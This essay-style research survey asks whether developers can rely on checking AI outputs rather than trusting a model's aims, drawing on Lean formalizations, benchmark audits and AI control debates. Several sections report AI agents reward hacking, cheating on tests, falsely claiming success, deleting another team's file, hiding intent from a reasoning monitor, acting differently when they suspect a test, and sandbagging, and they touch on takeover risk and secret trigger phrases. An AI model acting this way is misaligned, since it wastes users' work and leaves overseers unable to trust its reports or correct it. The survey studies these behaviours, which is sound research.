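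Sandroni's theorem seems more relevant to practical forecasting than Fortnow and Vohra suggest in their 2006 report. Real weather data almost never encode a correct factorization, so nearly everyone passes the factoring test, and a tester learns nothing about rain from it. Gaming the tests that people actually use also takes little computation. According to *Expressible inspections* (2013), researchers have found a fast algorithm for gaming each calibration test.

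In the factoring test, an AI that games the test is as useful as an honest one. A user who wants factors can get them from it in a hundred tries, even if it aims only to pass.

Foster and Vohra warn, based on the same result, that a tester should be skeptical when a forecaster vastly more complicated than her test passes it, because he may have passed through computing power rather than knowledge of the weather. Fortnow and Vohra also prove that a tester can catch every forecaster who works within a given limit on computing time, but her test needs somewhat more time than that limit. AI developers are usually in the opposite position, since a large model is far more complicated than most of the checks they run on it. The warning applies when a check is a proxy for what the developers want. It doesn't apply when the check measures exactly what they want, as when they check a number's factors,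 which are correct however complicated the machine that found them.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Of the things AI models now produce, mathematical proofs come closest to a list of factors. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. The author has to spell out every step, including the ones a human reader would skip. Lean's core, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, and nobody has to trust the author.

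The history of Fermat's Last Theorem shows the difference from ordinary checking. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into an intensive review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took about a year to repair. The published proof was 129 pages long.

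Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents running one of the company's AI models wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The only mathematical guidance from a person was an occasional instruction about what to work on next.

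Hardly anyone will read 13 million lines, but confidence in the theorem doesn't depend on that or on the agents' aims. An agent trying only to get Lean to accept its work would still have had to produce a valid proof.

Axiom Math used the same method on a much longer proof. Finite groups describe symmetries, such as the 24 ways of rotating a cube so that it looks the same, and all of them are built from finite simple groups. The proof that mathematicians have a complete list of these simple groups covers roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version of about 43.1 million lines.

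In this case, the computer check was stricter than the human one it replaced. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a flaw that the literature had missed in a published argument for one of the main steps, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. They proved the theorem by another route. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though the published proof was wrong.

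Both of these theorems already had human proofs to follow, but Lean can also check new results because it doesn't need a human proof for comparison. According to Anthropic, many recent results by its Claude models came with Lean versions developed alongside the proofs. Claude also appears to use partial Lean proofs to check its hypotheses as it works.

### What people still have to read

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone writing out Fermat's Last Theorem accidentally covered only exponents divisible by four. Lean would accept a correct proof of this much easier statement, which Fermat himself knew how to prove. The mistake would be in one line at the top, so checking the millions of lines below would not reveal it.

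Anthropic guarded against this by using a program to confirm that its statement matched the one already in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. It also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because the author of a Lean file can add axioms, including the theorem itself.

Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to state, since it mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to state because it is a list of many kinds of group, and a reader who wants to be sure of the statement has to check the definition of each kind. In a discussion among Lean users in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), Johan Commelin pointed out that one existing formal statement of the classification included only the half that every finite simple group is on the list, and left out the half that every group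 on the list is simple. Peiran Wu added that someone should also prove that the listed groups are finite.

In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) works on that other half. He constructs eight infinite families of groups and 15 of the 26 exceptional, or sporadic, groups, and proves that they are simple. He does not try to prove that the list is complete. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted a proof about "the classification" could easily think he had proved the list complete.

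With the checker, people therefore need to read only the statement and its definitions, which is much less work than reading the proof. But they still need to know the subject.

### Getting work from models that may have other aims

Little of what people want from AI can be checked with a proof checker, but the researcher Carl Shulman thinks humans can judge AI outputs without trusting the AI well beyond those cases. In a two-part interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, he argued that humans can verify significantly more than they can do themselves, so they could get useful research from AIs they didn't fully trust, including research on how to align AIs.

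In one of his examples, developers train a model to break into a computer with no network connection and make a blue banana appear on the screen. If the banana appears, the developers know that their security has a hole, even if nobody understands how the model got in. He would test lie detectors for AI in a similar way. Developers would train a model to claim that the sky is green while a detector examined its internal workings. If the model eventually got the claim past the detector, they would know not to rely on the detector.

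Shulman also expects training to keep the model working hard. Developers train models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In the first part of the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he contrasts this with policing. A police force that catches one crime in a million will deter almost nobody, but if people review a thousand random samples of a model's code and train the model on their verdicts, they change every later copy of it. Its work should then be good whenever a human looks at it. He thinks a model is relatively unlikely to be able to systematically hide its abilities while training directly rewards it for using them, though he wants researchers to test this.

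Shulman did not conclude that developers can neglect alignment. A model that lied only when it was certain of getting away with it would be very hard to tell from an honest one during training. He compared the danger to King Lear's mistake of handing his kingdom to daughters who flattered him and treated him well only while he had power over them. Shulman put the chance of an AI takeover at one in four or one in five. He called getting alignment research from untrusted models at the last minute a "genuinely terrifying process" and saw it as a second chance if earlier efforts failed. If there were time, he would have many weaker models work on separate small pieces of the problem, which would be slower but would make it harder for each model to do serious damage while doing its work.

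AI control is the effort to get useful work from untrusted models. Researchers in this field assume that a capable model may have hidden aims, and they try to arrange its work to limit the harm it could do. Alignment research, by contrast, tries to give the model the right aims.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study the effects of AI on society, give alignment a smaller role than Shulman does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the main defenses against misaligned AI lie "downstream" of the model, in the systems and institutions around it. They start with misuse by people. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so email filters and secure browsers protect people better than the model's refusals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect stronger security of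 this kind to help against a misaligned model too.

They also point out that organizations don't hand important decisions to an untried system. If a robot sent to buy paperclips tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an important engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it.

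Narayanan and Kapoor say they are not against alignment, and they credit it with making language models' outputs less harmful. They favor audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and automatic shutoffs, all of which they call "control", a broader use of the word than in AI control research. They prefer these measures to having a person approve every output, because they expect that person to start approving outputs without checking them, or her employer to lose out to a less careful rival.

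Kapoor and Narayanan's confidence depends partly on a prediction that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI's help. The Fermat project makes that comparison harder to interpret, because the researcher who started it worked with AI but did not supervise 13 million lines of mathematics. Lean checked them, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point about downstream defenses better than it supports their prediction. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they still favor strengthening society's defenses over restricting models, but that essay concerns misuse by people, not models with aims of their own.

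### How an AI model differs from a forecaster

A developer who judges a model by its outputs resembles Olszewski and Peski's decision maker, who could hire an adviser without knowing whether he was a fraud. The developer is better off in one way, because he can often check outputs before using them and discard any that fail, while the decision maker has to act on a forecast before she finds out whether it was any good. Several of the agents' early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem went wrong, but nobody had relied on them, so Anthropic lost little more than time and computing power.

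Developers can also build up a record much faster than a weather forecaster who makes one forecast a day, because they can run a model thousands of times a day on tasks of their choosing. But copies of a model are likely to share its faults and aims, so a thousand successes on similar tasks are less reassuring than successes by a thousand unrelated experts. If the developers retrain the model, part of the record describes a version they no longer use.

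Everyone can see whether it rained, whether or not they took an umbrella. A proof written in Lean is just as easy to judge, because Lean either accepts it or doesn't. A developer can see whether a program passes her tests, but she may not see a backdoor, which is a hidden way in for an attacker. If a model advises a researcher on which line of research to pursue, she may wait years for a result. Even then, like Babichenko's public, she won't know how the other choice would have turned out.

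Olszewski and Peski's contracts work only if the decision maker can lose a limited amount in one period. The losses that a model with access to a company's servers could cause have no such natural limit. Shulman warns that if an AI began to take over the servers meant to contain it, people might not be able to recover. The developer therefore has to create the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals help with this, particularly giving a system access only to what it needs and making its actions reversible.

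Finally, a forecaster only gives advice, so he can harm his client only through what she does with it. An AI agent may run programs, change files and send messages without anyone deciding whether it should. Even in the Fermat project, Lean checked the proof but not what else the agents did on Anthropic's computers during those 11 days. A developer can limit the model to giving advice by having it propose each step for a person or another program to approve or reject. But this sacrifices some of the speed that made the model attractive, and a person who has to approve thousands of steps may stop reading them.

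### The argument in four premises

The strongest case for judging AI by its outputs combines Shulman's ideas about checking and training with the limits on access that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, though none of them states it in quite this form. The conclusion is that developers could get most of the benefit of an aligned model from one whose aims they don't know, which would make alignment less critical. The argument needs four premises.

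1. Passing the check means that the output is usable. This holds for a list of factors, and for a Lean proof once somebody has confirmed what the statement says. It is less certain for a program that passes its tests, because a model may find a way to pass them without doing the job. If the premise fails, the model may not even be harmless.
2. Training can draw out the model's full effort. A model that does acceptable work while hiding its best is like the informed broker who says 50% every day. The developer may be no worse off than without it, but it is not as good as honest. Shulman expects training to prevent this in most cases, and researchers have begun to test whether it does.
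3. A good record puts a limit on future losses. The developer needs some assurance that a model with thousands of good results will not use the next task to do more damage than all the earlier ones were worth. That assurance has to come from the record itself or from limits on what the model can do.
4. People can check enough of the important work. If they could check proofs and routine code but not research on alignment or advice about large decisions, they would still have to trust the model on the tasks where its aims matter most.

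## Does passing the check mean the output is usable?

A list of factors that multiplies out correctly gives the user everything she asked for, but code that passes its tests may still fall short. Tests check a program's results only on a set of cases. The program's owner also wants it to handle other cases, leave the rest of the project intact and make sense to the next person who changes it. A model that aims only to pass the tests can neglect all of this, and so can an honest model that doesn't know the project well. Some of the code that passes will therefore be of little use, even when the model hasn't cheated.

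### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of how well AI models write code. It has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each one, the model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before people fixed it. The model writes a change without seeing the tests. The change passes if the tests for the fix succeed and the older tests still do.

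OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that the tests often reject correct work. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16% of the whole set. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. In one case, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails.

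The other reason is that models had already seen some of the problems in training. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. For example, one problem's tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

A programmer with exactly the same bug could use a fix that the model remembered, but that fix is poor evidence of how the model would do on the next bug. Its usefulness therefore depends largely on whether the person running the check wants the output itself or wants to learn what the model can do.

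OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The pass rate of leading models on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Most of the flaws were again unfair to the models. But for 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers judged that the main problem was tests that covered too little, so someone who relied on a pass could end up using an incomplete fix.

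### What maintainers would accept

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into it, are best placed to judge whether code is usable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared maintainers' standards with automated tests in its *Research Update* (2025), which covered 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. AI agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but that nobody could easily use as it stood, because of missing tests, poor formatting or low overall quality.

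METR's own staff did the reviewing in that study, whereas METR (2026) used four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR scaled the models' acceptance rates to that baseline. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

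Some of the rejected changes were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the problem. Failures seem to have become less serious from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus. Opus passed maintainer review hardly more often, but many more of its failures involved only code quality.

These results probably understate what a developer could get from the same models. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. But METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the models.

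The coding company Cognition has since built a benchmark, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), that tests whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent works alone on a hard issue from a real project, and graders apply hidden tests and a list of criteria that maintainers wrote. The criteria cover correct behavior, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In a comparison that Anthropic published the next month, its own Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, at 49.1%. The score combines tests with the other criteria, so it doesn't show how many failing changes would have passed on tests alone. But it suggests that the strongest models still have trouble meeting maintainers' standards on hard issues.

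Epoch AI has tried something similar with its own work, much of which has no test suite. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a person's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated this with six recent models, none of which met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A manager who chose between them by benchmark would have missed a large difference in usefulness.

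Models did better on narrower work. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. But models tended to prefer their own output to better human work, which suggests that one model may not be reliable for checking another.

### How often agents cheat

These comparisons cover all the work that passed, whether or not the model gamed the check. Other researchers have tried to count cases of gaming, or reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure.

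The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks as agents, averaged over 25 scenarios. In late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

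A user sees only the outputs that pass, and cheating will be more common among those than among all runs if cheats pass more easily than honest work. Suppose a model cheats in a share $g$ of its runs, every cheat passes, and honest attempts pass with probability $h$. The share of accepted outputs that are gamed is then

$$\frac{g}{g+(1-g)h}.$$

The table applies this formula to the three rates from Gray Swan. The pass rates for honest work are invented.

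| Share of runs with cheating | Gamed share of accepted outputs if half of honest attempts pass | Gamed share if 5% of honest attempts pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1.6% | 14% |
| 8.0% | 15% | 63% |
| 62.8% | 77% | 97% |

Even if a model rarely cheats, gamed outputs can make up a large share of those that pass the check when the work is hard. This would be true even if difficulty didn't affect how often the model cheats, though it probably does.

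Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a secret string called a flag. He ran each exercise under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the flag from files belonging to the test setup.

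The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested five models on cyber tasks in 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Earlier audits found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites a figure of 0.3% from NIST, the US standards agency, for logs of a similar set of exercises. NIST searched old transcripts with an automated tool and had people confirm each case, but it warns that the tool may have missed some. The rate also depends on whether models have internet access, since they need it to look up published solutions.

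The MALT dataset shows how hard it is to count cases of reward hacking. METR (2025) assembled it from transcripts of agents at work, including 103 examples of unprompted reward hacking. It also includes 8,229 runs that METR presumed harmless without reading them all. The expected labeling error of 6% would mean about 490 of these runs are mislabeled, nearly five times the number of known examples. MALT is also a collection of examples rather than a random sample, so the 103 can't be used to estimate how often reward hacking occurs.

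### Cheating on impossible tasks

If no honest answer can pass the check, every accepted output is gamed. In 17 experiments, Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave 20,111 agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code that satisfied the faulty test. An honest agent could report the fault, or submit correct code and fail.

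Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna model. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Adding one sentence, stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted, raised cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of past submissions. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

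Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. So a model given an impossible task won't necessarily cheat, even after seeing an example.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled as rejected by the reviewer. A developer with such a reviewer would be fairly safe from bad code but would lose about a third of her agents' work. In the terms used earlier, the agents would be close to "harmless" but well short of "as good as honest".

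Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. The cheat also shows other agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats. Either way, one faulty test can let through many bad outputs, because the agents learn from each other how to pass it.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in networks with warnings, compared with 30% in networks without them.

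Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen a cheat pass on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started the first problem with an empty record. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly vanished. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

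### Models that work for the grader

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually another program, scores the model's outputs. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which of these it learned.

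In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish a model's pursuit of reward from its concern for its developers' wishes. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model cared only about its developers' wishes, the copy that believed they preferred honesty would keep the promise more often.

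Beliefs about the grader had a larger effect on OpenAI's o3 later in its training. In an earlier version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy did so 24% of the time, a difference of 16 points. In a version from late in the same training, the figures were 87% and 9%, a difference of 78 points.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. Its behavior changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

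These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the effect may differ in size in released models. It is still evidence that reinforcement learning aimed only at ability can unintentionally produce a model that optimizes for its grader.

This is only partial evidence against the view that only outputs matter. A model that aims to satisfy its grader is as useful as an honest one when the grader's criteria exactly match what the user wants, and a better grader should improve its work. Problems arise when the criteria differ from what the user wants, or when there is no grader.

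### How much a gamed output is worth

None of these studies sorts gamed outputs by their value to a user, so any estimate has to be rough. A gamed output may be as good as an honest one, worse but still usable, or worthless.

Gamed output that passes the check is as good as honest output when the check covers everything the user wants, as a proof checker does once somebody has confirmed that the statement being proved is the intended one. In METR's comparison of code changes, about half of those that passed the tests also satisfied maintainers, after the adjustment for human-written work. Changes that a model chose only because they would pass probably did worse, so fewer than half of gamed changes from models of that period are likely to have been as good as honest ones.

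Outputs that are worse but usable seem to be common in everyday coding. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent, asked to update a project's tests, deleted a test it had failed to convert and announced that the tests were converted. It reported converting 16 others in the same file. If that was true, the user got most of what she wanted. But a partly gamed output is much easier to use when the model reports what it left out. If the user had known about the missing test, she could have written it herself. Because of the false announcement, she may not have found out until something broke.

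User reports are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An automated classifier rated 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. But only 6% of the complaints concerned reward hacking, and they exclude any cheating that users didn't notice.

A gamed output is worthless when the model skipped the part the user needed. Some of the changes in METR's study passed the tests without fixing the original problem. More than a third of the passes in Kouremetis's exercises were cheated, and these are worthless too, because the flag is only useful as evidence that the model can break in. The agent that deleted another team's file left its user worse off than if it had never run.

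Passing the check therefore means the output is usable for a few exact checks, but not in general. A developer who merges whatever passes her tests will get much usable code, some that needs repair and a little that does damage. Whether she is better off with the model than without it depends on how much work it takes to find the bad code. The evidence gives her no reason to expect results as good as an honest model's.

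### Can developers fix the checks?

One response to these problems is to improve the checks. Developers can hide the tests, cover more cases, add maintainers' criteria as FrontierCode does, and have a second model read the code. NIST recommends that evaluators actively search for cheating. Models also reduce the work involved. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI used agents to run the tests and inspect the code, and it says evaluation flaws are easier to detect now than they were a short time ago.

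Some recent models cheat at low rates, so improvement is possible. Instructions help too. Kouremetis found that stern warnings cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the warnings, and much of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test system.

Coding benchmarks suggest that good checks are hard to write. Three experts independently reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified, yet at least 16% of the problems were still flawed. A stricter test catches more incomplete fixes but also rejects more correct ones, and OpenAI found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests both accepted some incomplete fixes and rejected some correct ones.

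Training against a check can also make it less reliable. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor that read a model's reasoning and could detect reward hacking. When the researchers made the monitor's output part of the training reward and trained hard enough, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid its intent. This suggests keeping at least one check out of training so that developers can use it to find what the others missed.

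Low cheating rates have a similar weakness. Højmark and colleagues show that models can recognize a test of reward-seeking and choose the answer that will look good. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. If a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested, it could have a low cheating rate in tests and still cheat in ordinary use.

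### Following accepted outputs into use

The most direct evidence would come from following accepted outputs in use. Researchers could do this with two versions of one model, one of them trained to reward-hack. Højmark and colleagues studied such a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and found it more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences as the original. Using a single model would avoid confusing a difference in gaming with a difference in ability, provided the training had not also changed how well the model could code.

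Both versions would work on the same tasks and face the same tests. Maintainers would merge every change that passed, without knowing which version had written it. Over the following months, the researchers would record how many bugs each change caused, how long people spent repairing it and whether the project eventually removed it. They would also randomly assign some tasks to people working without the model, to find out whether the gaming version was at least harmless.

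The experiment would need a manageable sample to compare ordinary faults. If 10% of the honest version's accepted changes later needed repair and 15% of the gaming version's did, about 700 accepted changes from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with stricter tests. If the difference in repair rates disappeared, that would be good evidence that better checks can make a model that games its tests as useful as an honest one, at least for that kind of code.

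## Can a model that is holding back be trained to do its best?

An output can be usable and still be much worse than the model could have produced. The informed broker's daily forecast of 50% was an example. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging", and they use "elicitation" to mean trying to bring out a model's full ability. If training could reliably elicit that ability, a developer might get the work an honest model would do from a model with other aims.

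### Carlsmith's hypothesis

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put this idea into a testable form in 2023 with his "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis. He proposed that, with rare exceptions, if a model not wildly beyond human ability can do a task, and people can check whether it has done it, then existing training methods can get it to do the task. Carlsmith borrows Shulman's blue banana example and supposes that the model can hack the computer but would hate nothing more than to do so. Under the hypothesis, developers can probably still train it to make the banana appear.

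Training rewards a model's successes whatever the motive behind them. Shulman's interviewer asked him about a communist spy on the Manhattan Project, who had to do good physics to keep his job but stayed loyal to the other side. Shulman replied that, unlike a model in training, the spy didn't have his nervous system wired to his supervisors' praise and adjusted a little each time he happened to help.

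A simple model of training makes this more precise. Suppose the model gives each possible answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, and that an adjustable number $z_y$ controls how likely that answer is. If $r(y)$ is the reward for the answer and $J$ is the model's average reward, then under the usual way of turning such numbers into probabilities, training pushes $z_y$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_y}=\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-J\bigr).$$

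Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if its reward is above average. The update formula includes the probability that the model already gives that answer, but not the model's motives.

Carlsmith was unsure whether his hypothesis was true. He also stated a weaker one, limited to tasks that people can already do. For those tasks, people can show the model correct examples instead of waiting for it to succeed on its own. The experiments so far support the weaker hypothesis much better than the original.

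### What "capable" means

One critic replied that the hypothesis might be empty. Researchers often count a model as capable of a task if it can do the task after a little fine-tuning (further training on that task). By that definition, training can draw out every ability, because only what training can draw out counts as an ability. Other definitions make the hypothesis too easy to refute. Suppose $1,000 of fine-tuning gets a model to succeed half the time, and $1 million gets it to succeed 95% of the time. It isn't obvious whether the cheaper attempt failed to draw out an ability the model already had or the expensive one taught it a new skill.

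Another participant in the discussion suggested definitions that would solve this problem. A model counts as capable if it would start doing the task after training on a small set of good examples, say 1,000 at most, even if nobody has those examples. A model that has its own goals and might be able to resist training counts as capable if it would do the task whenever that served its goals. Developers "can get it to do the task" if they would succeed with a large budget, such as 1% of the cost of the model's original training. These definitions make the hypothesis a real claim, that a large budget and a reliable check can replace the missing examples.

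This repair is impractical for a developer who wants a thousand different abilities, because spending 1% of the model's original cost on each would come to ten times that cost. The developer might instead train the model hard on ten tasks and hope that it stops holding back on the rest. Whether this works depends on how selectively the model holds back.

### Answers the model never tries

The other main objection is that training has nothing to strengthen if the model practically never gives the right answer. The factor $\pi(y)$ in the formula is then close to zero, so even a large reward has little effect. One commenter compared this to avoiding nicotine addiction by never trying nicotine.

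A secret phrase is the clearest example of something training may fail to draw out of a model. Suppose copies of a model would recognize some phrase as a signal to act against their developers. The developers could check a candidate phrase by showing it to another copy in a safe setting. But if the phrase has five words from a list of 10,000, there are $10^{20}$ possibilities. A billion random guesses would have about a 1 in 100 billion chance of including the right one, and a model that deliberately avoided the phrase would do even worse.

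Most useful work is less like a secret phrase, because people know something about how to do it. Carlsmith thinks much depends on whether the model can tell what they know. If it fails at a task they can demonstrate, they can train it on the demonstration, which may change the aims it wanted to protect. A cautious model would therefore hold back only on tasks it was sure nobody else could do. Carlsmith points out that on other tasks, the model's uncertainty would be preventing the sandbagging, rather than the power of training.

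In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger sorts evaluations by what a tester must assume about the model before trusting the result.

| Kind of evaluation | What the tester needs | What she must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model the task with no special training | A set of tasks | The model isn't gaming the evaluation |
| Train it on the task by reinforcement learning first | A way to score attempts | It isn't avoiding the attempts that would earn a reward ("exploration hacking") |
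| Train it on examples of the same kind as the test | Correct examples | It can't control how training changes it ("gradient hacking") |
| Study its internal workings | A reliable way to understand them | Hubinger writes "???" |

Hubinger expects the first assumption to fail for advanced models. He thinks gradient hacking would be very difficult because the model would have to predict how training would alter its own thinking. He would therefore trust training on correct examples until models are well beyond human ability. Reinforcement learning, which comes in between, needs no examples, so it is useful for tasks that people can judge but not do. Those are also the tasks on which a model can most safely hold back.

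He suggests combining the two methods. Developers would first train the model on the best examples people can produce, even if those examples are weak, and then use reinforcement learning to improve on them. This should work as long as the model has trouble telling which tasks people could have demonstrated.

Neither method shows what the model would choose to do without the training, so Hubinger recommends them for measuring ability but not alignment.

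### Experiments with correct examples

To test elicitation, researchers need a model with a known ability that it doesn't normally show. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models by training them to do their best when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Including the password shows what the model can do without further training, which answers the objection about the word "capable".

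The researchers then tried to restore the ability without using the password. The models had about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than the weaker model but short of its own full ability, however many examples it was trained on.

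Later work extended the good results to larger models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave one team of researchers five models without telling them that two were holding back. Both were based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Training either model on one correct worked example from a test restored its full performance on that test.

Training on a different task was less reliable. One of the two models held back on many tests, and training it on an example from nearly any of them improved its results on the others. The second held back only on a set of hacking exercises, and training it on examples from other tests did not improve its results there. So training on ten tasks to improve performance on a thousand might work with a model that always holds back, but probably not with one that does so only on certain tasks.

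Training sometimes improved honest models too, in one case by ten percentage points on a set of hard science questions. Partly for this reason, the team classified only two of the five models correctly, even after training them. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect. A developer who only wants good work may not mind, because she can give every model the extra training without knowing which ones need it.

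Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, measured recovery as a share of the gap between a model's locked and unlocked scores. In eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap on school science questions. (A figure above 100% means that the model finished slightly better than it had been with the password.)

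They got similar results without retraining, by setting a few of the model's internal signals to the values they take when it answers honestly. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' internal activity when they answered honestly and when they were told to answer wrongly. Switching off a small share of the components whose connections had weakened most restored part of the lost performance, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were answering honestly. Both methods need a sample of the model behaving honestly. Le and colleagues call getting this sample the hard part, since a model that always held back would never produce one.

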